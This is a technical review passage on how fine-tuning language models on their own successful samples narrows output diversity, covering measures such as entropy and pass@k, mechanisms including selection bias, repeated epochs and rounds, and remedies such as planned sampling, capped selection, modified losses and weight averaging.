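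Xie and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about SFT. They trained experts from four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and collected the experts' successful trajectories. They then merged the experts using SFT, on-policy distillation and two intermediate methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. All four methods reached almost the same accuracy. On-policy distillation used 14.8 times as many training GPU-hours as SFT on a mixture of maths, instruction following and agent tasks, and 23.1 times as many on three agent tasks. SFT also requires collecting the trajectories, but only once.

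The two findings are compatible. Thinking Machines estimated what it would take to gain another ten points through SFT on a different model's text, at a stage where each further point takes many more examples. Xie and colleagues used experts that had started from the same weights as the student, so the experts' trajectories were already close to what the student would write, and a few passes over them were enough.

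SFT did reduce performance outside the training domains. On unrelated benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 3.0 points in the first setting and 2.0 in the second. With on-policy distillation, it lost 0.8 points in the first and gained 0.6 in the second. Thinking Machines saw a similar effect when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered samples. In theory this should change nothing, but instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines suggested that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, and that these small errors build up. Training a model on its own successful samples presumably causes the same problem, in addition to any effects of the selection.

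Poor tuning may explain why RFT looks much weaker in some papers. *Open-MOPD* (2026) merges three experts into a 3-billion-parameter model by on-policy distillation and recovers 83.4% of their gains. It recovered only 35.6% before its developers balanced the training between domains. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) lists a recovery of only 12.6% for RFT on the same benchmarks. RFT scored slightly higher than distillation at maths (23.4 against 22.4), but its instruction-following score fell from 41.5 to 36.9, while distillation raised it to 49.6.

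Averaged over the domains, the two methods differ by 4.7 points. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, changing only the learning rate moved SFT's validation score by as much as 11.3 points. When they retrained the SFT baseline on *Open-MOPD*'s released data, with successful expert trajectories and its own learning rate, it reached about the same accuracy as on-policy distillation.

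## When does it narrow what the model does?

Training on successes is meant to cause some narrowing, because a model that has stopped making mistakes writes less varied answers than one that still makes them. Narrowing is unwanted when the model also loses good answers, such as a second proof of a theorem or a rare approach that is the only one that works on certain hard problems.

If the score is pass-or-fail, rollouts are unlimited and the model fits the filtered data perfectly, filtering causes only the wanted kind of narrowing. It removes failures without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers. Real training departs from this ideal in at least five ways, and each can change those relative probabilities.

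Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the two kinds of narrowing in Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, first among all 16 and then among the correct ones. Any loss of variety that persists among the correct answers is unwanted. The share of the loss that persisted was 83% on a test of precise instruction following, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of short programming problems and less than 10% on another. Most of the supervised training data for these models came from other models, so the percentages don't carry over to RFT, but they show how much the unwanted share depends on the task.

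### Entropy, strategy counts and pass@k

Suppose a model solves a problem by strategy A in 9% of rollouts and by strategy B in 1%. The other 90% fail in 90 different ways, each 1% of the time. The table compares this model with two possible results of training, one that keeps both strategies in the same nine-to-one ratio and one that keeps only A.

| Model | Entropy (nats) | Correct strategies found in 16 rollouts (average) | pass@16 |
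|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.41 | 0.93 | 81% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.33 | 1.81 | 100% |
| 100% A | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Entropy here is $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, summed over complete answers. It falls by more than four nats when the failures disappear, which is entirely desirable, and by only another 0.33 nats when B disappears. A large fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence of harm. The strategy count rises when successes become common and falls when B disappears, so it ranks the rows correctly. Pass@16 can't distinguish the last two rows, because A alone solves the problem.

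Researchers usually compute entropy per token, which can overstate how varied a model's answers are, because a model can word the same idea in many ways. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) compared two training methods on science questions and found that the models with higher token entropy gained less from extra attempts. Karouzos and colleagues found that, over the training of one Olmo 3 model, a measure of varied wording in creative writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level and output-level variety differently.

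Strategy counts come closest to measuring what matters, but someone has to define a strategy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues made this easy with a task in which the model must find a path through a graph. Each route passes through one category of things, such as birds or fruits, so a program can count the categories that appear in 64 rollouts. For proofs and essays, researchers usually fall back on a second model to judge how similar two texts are.

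Pass@k needs no such definition, but it registers the loss of a strategy only if some problems require that strategy.

### Scores that rank the good answers

Graded scores are the simplest way to change the odds. Suppose the developer keeps the best of 16 rollouts, and A scores slightly higher than B. The developer keeps A whenever it appears, which happens on 78% of prompts. They keep B only when it appears and A doesn't, which happens on 3.6%. The odds of A to B rise from 9:1 to about 22:1.

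If B scores slightly higher instead, it wins on 15% of prompts and A on 67%, so the odds of A over B fall to about 4.5:1. More sampling strengthens the effect in both directions. With 64 rollouts, the odds become about 820:1 if A scores higher and 1.1:1 if B does.

Graded scores narrow what the model does when they favour answers it already gave often. Scores based on human preferences may do this. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses to which base models give higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Length limits and tie-breaks that favour short answers could increase or reduce the narrowing, depending on whether the common strategy is also the short one.

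### Too few samples

With a pass-or-fail score, A and B tie. The kept samples still contain nine As for every B on average, but about 85% of prompts have no B among their samples ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$). The developer would need about 300 rollouts per prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing B at any given one.

How much this matters depends on whether the model can learn B from other prompts. If B is a broad approach, such as drawing a diagram, the model can learn it from prompts whose samples include it and try it on others. If B is a trick specific to one problem, and that problem's samples don't contain it, the training data has no examples of it.

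Random selection can also reduce variety without favouring either strategy. Suppose successful trajectories use strategy A nine times as often as B, and the developer keeps one random success per prompt, which the model memorises. The model then always uses A on nine in ten prompts and always uses B on the rest. The odds across prompts are still 9:1, but the model has only one answer to each prompt.

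Skobelev and colleagues express this with the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a distribution $p$ it is $C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$. If $p$ is the distribution that the training data come from and $q$ is the fitted model, then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = V + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p\cdot b$$

Here $V$ is the total variance of the model's probabilities across independent training runs, and $b$ is the average error in those probabilities. In the example, $C(p) = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The errors cancel on average, so $b = 0$, but $V = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$, and the model's collision probability is 1.

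The first two terms are never negative, so noise from small samples pushes towards repetition. The last term can be negative, so a fine-tuned model can end up more varied than its data. This can happen, for example, when the starting model spreads its probability too widely and training only partly corrects it.

### Easy prompts dominate the data

A dataset that keeps every successful trajectory consists mostly of solutions to easy problems, as Chaudhry's did. This imbalance affects which problems the model practises, and it can also change which strategies the model uses.

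Suppose nine in ten problems can be solved only with strategy A, and the rest only with strategy B. The model can't tell the two kinds apart, so it tries A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time on every problem. A succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all rollouts, and B in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the model learns the overall mixture of strategies from these successes, its odds of trying A rather than B rise from 9:1 to 81:1.

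Pass@1 rises from 82% to 89% because A is usually the right choice. Pass@16 falls from 98% to 92% because 16 attempts now usually contain no B. This drop occurs even with a perfect verifier and an arbitrarily large sample, because training weights each problem by how often the model already solves it. If every problem had contributed the same number of successes, the odds of A to B would have stayed at 9:1.

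Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found this imbalance in practice. Compared with the original training set, the solutions their models generated to competition problems covered fewer hard problems, were shorter and used more predictable words. On grade-school problems, three of their four models did worse with only one or two samples per problem than when trained on human solutions alone. More samples helped, but the models improved most in the first round and stopped improving after the third.

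They then added a reference solution for every problem the model had failed to solve, and accuracy rose at every number of samples. This fits the view that a lack of hard problems in the training data caused the plateau. But besides improving the balance of the data, the added solutions contained reasoning that the model had not produced itself.

### Repeated epochs

Developers usually train the model on the kept solutions several times. Each pass raises the probability of those exact texts, and a model with enough capacity will eventually put nearly all its probability on them. If the dataset has only one solution per problem, little probability is left for other solutions.

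*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that the share of problems solved when a model had many attempts fell over successive epochs of ordinary cross-entropy training, and attributes this to overconfidence. The researchers fine-tuned a model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and calculated the probability it gave its own greedy answer to each test problem. Many of these probabilities were very high, but only some of the confident answers were right. The same pattern appeared on the 2024 AIME.

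Overconfidence hurts repeated sampling most when the favoured answer is wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.99, then 64 attempts have only a 47% chance of producing any other answer, right or wrong. If that probability is 0.9, the chance is over 99%.

Havrilla and colleagues' result with human solutions fits this, since four passes gave better greedy accuracy than two but lower pass@96. In Chaudhry's experiment, the RFT models trained for eight epochs also had a slightly lower pass@64 than those trained for four. This is weak support, because the runs also differed in their prompts and the test had only 100 problems.

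### Repeated rounds

Repeating the training compounds any existing bias. In the example with two kinds of problem, each further round multiplies the odds by nine, so 81:1 becomes 729:1. A small preference in a graded score compounds in the same way.

Chance losses also compound over rounds. Suppose each round keeps ten successes at a prompt, and the model then reproduces their proportions exactly. Strategy B starts with a 10% share, so there is a 35% chance that none of the ten uses it. If none does, B never returns at that prompt, because every later sample comes from a model that doesn't use it. The chance that two random successes use different strategies starts at 18% and shrinks on average by a tenth each round, to about 11% after five rounds and 6% after ten. Biologists call this genetic drift. B takes over at a few prompts, so its average share across many prompts can hide the loss.

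Restarting each round from the base weights doesn't by itself prevent narrowing, because the training data still come from the latest model. Whether the developer keeps the older data does matter. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites work showing that this kind of collapse happens only when synthetic data replace real data, and that accumulating both keeps the error bounded.

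In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) tested repeated rounds of sampling and training on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After first training the models on reference answers, they sampled 50 answers per problem in each round and trained on the correct ones, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or on each in alternation. Single-attempt accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or dipped. For the oldest model, fine-tuning on correct answers raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 41.6% to 53.9%. Over the same rounds, the variety of solutions and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem both fell.

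### The case of text-davinci-002

Much of the early discussion of narrowing concerned text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) collected examples of it. When asked whether bugs are real, the model almost always replied that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly across the range.

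Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the model produced nonsense rather than a different answer. When a sentence was altered halfway through a reply, the model usually followed the change for a while, then returned to nearly the same ending. So training had done more than sharpen the probabilities overall, which a higher temperature would have reversed.

OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. This is much closer to imitating the best-scoring samples than to reinforcement learning. The post's original title therefore wrongly named RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as the cause. RLHF trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

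Imitation may not have caused the narrowing. According to an OpenAI researcher, the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few if any from base models. If the previously trained models already produced a narrow range of outputs, fine-tuning may only have copied that narrowness.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The later model did not favour 97, and across four prompts asking for a random number, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point, while plain fine-tuning has no such penalty. It also argues that samples from RLHF models probably did not cause the collapse in text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-003 had not collapsed. But the samples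 came from models earlier than text-davinci-003, which may have behaved differently.

Commenters disputed the comparison. One had found that text-davinci-003 wrote far less varied poetry than text-davinci-002, and pointed out that next-token entropy can miss this because a model may have many choices at every word and still end every story the same way. Another noted that OpenAI had not built either model from davinci, and the post's author then switched to the correct base model, code-davinci-002.

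The case shows that a model fine-tuned on top-rated samples can be extremely narrow, whatever the cause. But a few prompts that ask for random numbers aren't enough to determine which training method narrows a model more.

### Controlled comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their own models, so there is no doubt about where the data came from. They taught a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on human summaries and then by RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in both wording and meaning, but there was no meaningful difference in how often they contradicted one another.

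They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, with no further training. Across different posts, the best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's in wording and meaning, while RLHF's were slightly less varied. Selection by a reward model can't fully explain that loss, since best-of-16 used one too. However, they didn't include best-of-16 when they compared summaries of the same post, which is where the A and B example predicts narrowing. They also didn't train a model on the selected summaries.

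The formula for the KL-penalised optimum suggests why RLHF might narrow a model so much. Kirk and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05. If one good summary scores 0.1 higher than another, the optimum multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{0.1/0.05} \approx 7.4$. By this formula, a heavier penalty should preserve more variety, but when they increased the penalty, variety among summaries of the same post fell. Training may not reach the optimum, so the formula is a poor guide to what a given penalty will do. On general instructions, they found no clear difference in variety between the methods, possibly because their measures were designed for short texts.

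Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied on-policy self-distillation, which Molfetta and colleagues used to learn from board-game searches. Here the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model, and it sees one of the model's own correct rollouts instead of a search record. If the teacher is the fixed starting policy $\pi_0$, and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ holds the student near that policy, the optimum is

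$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto G(y \mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_0(y \mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}, \qquad \log G(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y^+}\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x, y^+)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the correct rollout in the teacher's prompt, and $G$ is the geometric average of the probabilities that the teacher gives to $y$ across such rollouts. Compared with its original probability, an answer gets a higher $G$ if it resembles typical successes. Two equally correct answers therefore keep their original odds only if the examples support both to the same extent, on average.

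In the earlier case, A is at 9% and B at 1%, so nine in ten examples use A. Suppose that after an example of A, the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.02, and after an example of B, it gives A 0.2 and B 0.7. With $\beta = 0$, the optimum is a geometric average of the teacher's distributions, and the odds of A over B rise from 9:1 to about 27:1. The optimum for SFT on text written by the same teacher is the ordinary average, which gives about 9.4:1. The geometric average penalises B heavily because B is very unlikely after most examples. This narrowing comes from the objective, so more samples would not remove it.

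The table gives average accuracy on four sets of science questions, with one example per teacher.

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation was better than GRPO with one attempt and worse with 16, except with Olmo on materials science, where it was better in both cases. These results don't show that self-distillation lowered pass@16, because they don't compare it with the models before training.

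The evidence was clearer on the graph task, where the self-distilled model used the fewest categories of route and failed almost completely on graphs where many of the usual routes were blocked. Training it on varied demonstrations from other models instead of its own successes didn't help, as we would expect if the objective is the cause.

### Fine-tuning can also widen a model's range

Skobelev and colleagues started from the observation that cross-entropy training pulls a model towards its data, whether the data are narrower or broader than the model. They prove that the gap in collision probability is limited by how well the model fits:

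$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

If the data have a collision probability of 0.82 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the model's must lie between 0.72 and 0.92.

One study fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people in the same demographic group did. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio of model to human match rates was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could raise the ratio first. One model began close to the human level, but its ratio on a US survey rose to 2.2 early in training before it recovered. On programming problems, two of the models began with more varied solutions than human programmers and two with less varied ones, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

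Karouzos and colleagues saw something similar in the Olmo 3 family. One branch lost 62% of the base model's variety after SFT on reasoning text from just two teacher models. Further SFT on data from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the loss.

In both cases the data came from outside the model. Training a model on its own successes can't restore an approach it no longer samples. The theorem still applies, with the filtered successes as the target, but it guarantees only that a well-fitted model will be about as varied as those successes.

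### When to expect it

Some models trained on their own successes have improved at every number of attempts tested. Singh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned PaLM 2-L model had higher pass@k than the base model for every *k* they tested, and the gap was usually largest at one attempt. The fine-tuned model scored 48.8% on competition maths when the most common of 64 answers was used, against 44.0% for the base model. *OptProver* (2026), a system for formal theorem proving, used expert iteration and improved at one and 32 attempts. Most of the gain came in the first round.

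By contrast, none of Chaudhry's trained models beat the starting model at 64 attempts. Chaudhry also summarises a 2025 study of negative reinforcement, in which rewarding correct samples alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger *k*.

Part of the difference comes from how much the starting models could improve. Chaudhry's starting model already solved 98% of the problems within 64 attempts, so training had little room to raise that figure and much more room to lower it. A model that still fails on many problems after many attempts can gain more from better reasoning than it loses from reduced variety. Singh and colleagues also drew at least 32 samples per problem and kept no more than ten solutions to each, which limits two of the five mechanisms. A model can lose strategies even as its pass@k rises, as in the last row of the first table, so neither result shows that the models kept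 all their ways of solving a problem.

Unwanted narrowing is most likely when the score ranks common answers above equally good rare ones, or when some answers are so rare that the samples for most prompts don't include them. It is also likely when the developer keeps every success from easy prompts, trains on a small set for many epochs, or runs many rounds in which each new batch replaces the last. Starting from an already narrowed model makes all of this worse, because the samples that could have corrected it never appear.

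Training should narrow the model only a little if it uses a single round, a pass-or-fail verifier, many samples per prompt, a large and balanced set of prompts, and few epochs. Entropy will still fall sharply, because the model will produce fewer failed trajectories.

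## What keeps the model's range of behaviour wide?

Changing how the model generates its attempts can add strategies that ordinary sampling would miss, while filters, modified losses and changes to the weights can only preserve or restore what the model could already do.

### Generating different attempts

The simplest way to vary the attempts is to raise the sampling temperature. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) tested this on 1,833 hard programming problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, made four independent attempts at each problem. It solved 42 problems at the usual temperature of 0.85 and 64 at a temperature of 1.5. At 2.5, the text degraded and the number solved fell to 34.

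Their alternative makes the model choose its approaches before it writes any solution. In *verbalised sampling*, the model lists several approaches and estimates a probability for each. In GROOT, it builds a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm to use and then which data structure, and picks paths that differ in at least one decision. The model then solves the problem once with each approach, in separate prompts that tell it to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself. Software discards any answer that mentions the instruction. The training data contain only the original problem and the answer, so the trained model needs no special prompt.

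GROOT solved 155 of the 1,833 problems with four attempts at each. Gurung and colleagues estimate that independent sampling at the higher temperature would need about 26 attempts per problem to match that.

These are all *frontier* problems, which the untrained model solved in at most two of 64 independent attempts. The researchers trained the model only on correct answers to frontier problems, then tested it on two programming benchmarks that supplied no training data. The table shows results averaged over the two benchmarks.

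| Correct attempts used for training | Frontier, pass@8 | Frontier, pass@64 | All problems, pass@1 | All problems, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.9 | 5.2 | 21.8 | 34.3 |
| 4 independent samples per problem | 1.1 | 5.2 | 21.4 | 34.2 |
| 64 independent samples | 1.8 | 6.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 |
| 64 independent samples, temperature 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 21.9 | 36.0 |
| 4 samples with GROOT | 6.7 | 15.5 | 20.6 | 40.9 |
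| 4 samples with verbalised sampling | 7.6 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 42.0 |

The two planned methods did this with far less data. GROOT supplied 220 training examples and verbalised sampling supplied 194, compared with 749 from 64 independent samples per problem.

The researchers chose the frontier problems because the base model fails on them, so the frontier columns overstate the benefit. Over all problems, pass@64 rose by seven or eight points, still much more than it did with independent sampling.

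Generating the data took about 1.25 times as much computation per problem, but the larger drawback is that the trained model gives longer answers. On problems from the training benchmark, the base model hit the limit of 8,000 tokens in 3.4% of attempts, the GROOT model in 28% and the verbalised-sampling model in 33%. Hitting the limit probably explains the small drop in pass@1. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the GROOT and verbalised-sampling models scored 22.1% and 22.6% on a single attempt, slightly above the 21.5% of a model trained on independent samples, so a developer who wants the variety can accept either slightly lower accuracy or greater token use.

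The approach also worked on a task without right answers. The model had to plan about the next 200 words of a novel, and a plan succeeded if it made the real passage at least 15% easier to predict, measured by perplexity. Within 32 tries, the base model found a successful plan for 1.97% of passages. Training on independent samples raised this only to 2.08%, while verbalised sampling raised it to 4.08%.

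*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) varies the attempts without any planning, by injecting random embeddings (vectors like those that represent tokens inside the model). On hard maths problems, the share solved at least once in eight rollouts rose from 24% to 50%. Single-rollout accuracy also rose, from 5.5% to 17.5%, so the attempts became better as well as more varied. A model fine-tuned on the larger collection of solutions scored only 1.66 points higher than one fine-tuned on ordinary samples.

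### Why wrong attempts helped

Gurung and colleagues repeated the training with only the incorrect attempts. The table gives pass@64 on the frontier problems, where the base model scores 5.2.

| Source of attempts | Trained on correct ones | Trained on incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 independent samples | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 64 independent samples, temperature 1.5 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 4 samples with GROOT | 15.5 | 12.8 |
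| 4 samples with verbalised sampling | 17.5 | 14.8 |

The model trained on incorrect attempts from GROOT scored 12.8, while the one trained on correct independent attempts scored 7.9. The correct independent attempts are a weak baseline, however, because training on them barely improved the base model. Correctness still helped when the attempts were varied, adding 2.7 points with either method, but about three quarters of the gain doesn't depend on correct answers.

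The incorrect sets are much larger because nearly all of the roughly 7,300 attempts failed. But their size can't explain the result, since a similar number of incorrect independent attempts produced almost no gain.

Answer length is harder to rule out. Models trained on planned attempts reason for longer, which might help on hard problems even if their approaches don't vary. Extra sampling can't account for everything, because the GROOT model solved more frontier problems in eight attempts (6.7%) than the base model did in 64 (5.2%). Its answers would have to be over eight times as long to cancel that advantage. But longer reasoning within each attempt could be part of the cause, as could the habit of choosing an approach before starting. To separate these effects from that of variety, a developer could have the model plan one approach per problem and use it in all four attempts.

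How much a model can learn from incorrect attempts may also depend on the task. A program with the right algorithm and one bug fails, but a model can still learn the algorithm from it. Incorrect attempts at arithmetic word problems may be much less useful, because a wrong answer often comes from a wrong step.

Gurung and colleagues also report that training on these incorrect attempts improved the model more than training on correct ones from a teacher with 235 billion parameters. At the same token limit, training on the teacher's data gave a score of 12.4 on the two benchmarks, 0.4 points below GROOT and 2.4 below verbalised sampling. But on the benchmark that supplied the training problems, the teacher's data gave 36.5, compared with 26.4 for GROOT and 29.1 for verbalised sampling.

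### Choosing which attempts to keep

A cap on the number of solutions per problem keeps easy problems from dominating the data. Singh and colleagues allowed at most ten. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, 32 samples for each will yield about 29 solutions to the easy problem and three to the hard one. A cap of ten reduces that ratio from 9:1 to about 3:1.

*Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) goes further and keeps one random correct answer per question. This makes the ratio nearly 1:1 but discards every alternative solution. The only drawback of a cap is that it discards samples. Neither paper measures the effect of its cap.

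Removing near-duplicates protects different solutions to the same problem, provided the software can recognise the duplicates. Yuan and colleagues counted some solutions as distinct even though they hardly differed in strategy. Some use the same steps with an equation written differently, and others merge two steps into one.

*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) scores how much the reasoning in two correct solutions differs and picks the most dissimilar solutions to train on. The training set stayed at 300 examples, so more solutions per problem meant fewer problems. Compared with a model trained on one solution per problem, the resulting model gave more varied correct solutions to problems it solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, but less varied ones to problems it solved 13 or more times.

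At a larger scale, *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on varied solutions from three public collections, then applied the same reinforcement learning as in the comparison runs. Average maths accuracy was 4.9 to 18.5 points higher than after training on deliberately similar solutions. Few developers would choose similar solutions on purpose, so the comparison with random and other selection methods is more useful. It showed a relative gain of 1.2% to 10.8%. Selecting from 2.1 million solutions took about three hours on one CPU machine, while methods that ran every solution through a language model needed 64 to 232 GPU-hours.

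Without a verifier, repetition within each text can become the main problem. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, filters for this with an estimate of a text's *entropy rate*, which is high when the text keeps producing new phrases:

$$\hat H = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word $i$ that has not appeared earlier. In "the cat sat the cat ran", the values of $\Lambda_i$ are 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, which gives 1.72 bits per word, compared with 2.58 for six different words.

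Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own text for six generations, starting each from the previous generation's model. In every generation the model wrote 80 documents on fixed topics, and 40 of them became training data. Mitchell chose the 40 at random in one chain of six generations, chose those with the highest entropy rate in another, and in a third chose those where the model's own next-token probabilities were most spread out.

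| Change at generation 6, relative to random selection | Entropy-rate filter | Model-probability filter |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct three-word phrases | +42% | +7% |
| Vocabulary | +30% | +4% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | −19% | −3% |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. After one round of fine-tuning, the documents no longer differed much in model entropy, so filtering by entropy selected them almost at random. Selecting the documents that compress worst with gzip, a standard compression program, gave a smaller benefit (17% more distinct phrases).

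The entropy-rate filter takes under 10 milliseconds per document and needs no model, but it only slows the decline in variety. The documents it selected before any training averaged 3.98 bits per word. The entropy rate ended at 1.43 with the filter and 0.79 with random selection. The filter also didn't protect other abilities. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% in all three chains. Because the filter measures variety within a single document, it would not detect that every solution to a maths problem used the same strategy.

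### Changing the loss

An obvious way to keep probability spread out is to reward entropy during fine-tuning, by subtracting a bonus from the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \alpha\sum_t H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities after the text so far, $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus can do harm because many tokens have only one good value. After "8 × 3 =", any probability moved away from 24 goes to a mistake. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the plain bonus raised token entropy without improving pass@32. Restricting the bonus to the top 20% of tokens raised the average score from 50.4 to 52.3.

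A better-designed loss can keep the model's outputs more varied. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced GEM, which fits the data while keeping entropy as high as possible. With Llama-3.1-8B and repeated sampling, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points in chat and 8 in programming. It often matched the alternatives with half as many samples, and training took similar resources to cross-entropy. It also reduced forgetting of earlier abilities by 83%.

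Other changes to the loss make narrowing worse. For example, the token weighting that Wu, Zhou and colleagues proposed gives more weight to tokens that are already likely under the model. *PriFT* (2026) tested this weighting on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that pass@k was strong for small *k* but levelled off early. When the token weights came from the fixed pretrained model instead, pass@k stayed strong up to 64 attempts.

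Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, protect only the choice of content. They treat a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the result of two choices:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

The model first picks a subject $z$ with probability $R$, then the wording of the response with probability $Q$. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, although the developer may want to change only $Q$. So the researchers put short tags for details such as topic, place and characters before each passage of the pretraining text. During fine-tuning they tagged the responses too, but left the tags out of the loss. When the finished model answers a prompt, it writes tags first and then a response that fits them.

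They trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters this way and had them write stories. A second model then labelled each story's setting, genre and other features. For the largest size, the average entropy of these labels was 8.56 for an ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with annotations. Annotations thus recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in ordinary fine-tuning, though only 56% at 1 billion parameters and 73% at 0.6 billion. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning at every size.

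The main drawback is that a developer can't add the method to an existing model. A language model has to tag the pretraining text, and when the researchers skipped that stage, most of the benefit disappeared. The finished model must also write the tags every time, because without them the entropy fell back to 7.01. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags could name a proof strategy in mathematics, but they haven't tested this.

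### Changing the weights

Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S*, a model for programming, in two ways: restarting each round from the base model, and continuing from the latest model. Scores on the benchmark used for training were similar, but restarting gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

Restarting slows the narrowing of a model's behaviour but sometimes reduces accuracy. *Echo Chamber* (2025) ran expert iteration on models with 150 million parameters that had learned several solution formats. With restarts, the models showed no strong preference for any format, but they scored lower than models trained with PPO on a similar number of samples.

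A model's range of behaviour can keep narrowing even with restarts. In expert iteration by Havrilla and colleagues, the variety of correct solutions rose for two rounds, then fell while accuracy improved slightly. In *Break Step* (2026), models that started from fresh base weights in every generation still lost variety of wording when each generation reused the same random seed for sampling. Using a new seed each time is a precaution that requires no extra computation.

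Averaging weights is a cheap repair after training. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, take the final model and a checkpoint saved early in fine-tuning, usually after the first epoch, and average each pair of weights:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{final}}$$

The early checkpoint had higher pass@k for large *k*, and the final one had higher pass@1. The average of the two checkpoints did well on both measures. With a 2-billion-parameter model on competition maths, it scored 5% to 7% better than the final model when answers were selected from many samples by majority vote or with a reward model. Raising the temperature or stopping training early also increased variety, but lowered pass@1.

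Their explanation concerns how success is spread over problems. If $\mu$ is the average pass@1 and $\sigma^2$ its variance between problems, then for $k \ge 2$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \big((1-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2\big)^{k/2}$$

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With two attempts per problem, the first model's average success rate rises to 75%, while the second's stays at 50%. Long fine-tuning pushed models towards the second pattern, and averaging the weights partly reversed this while raising $\mu$.

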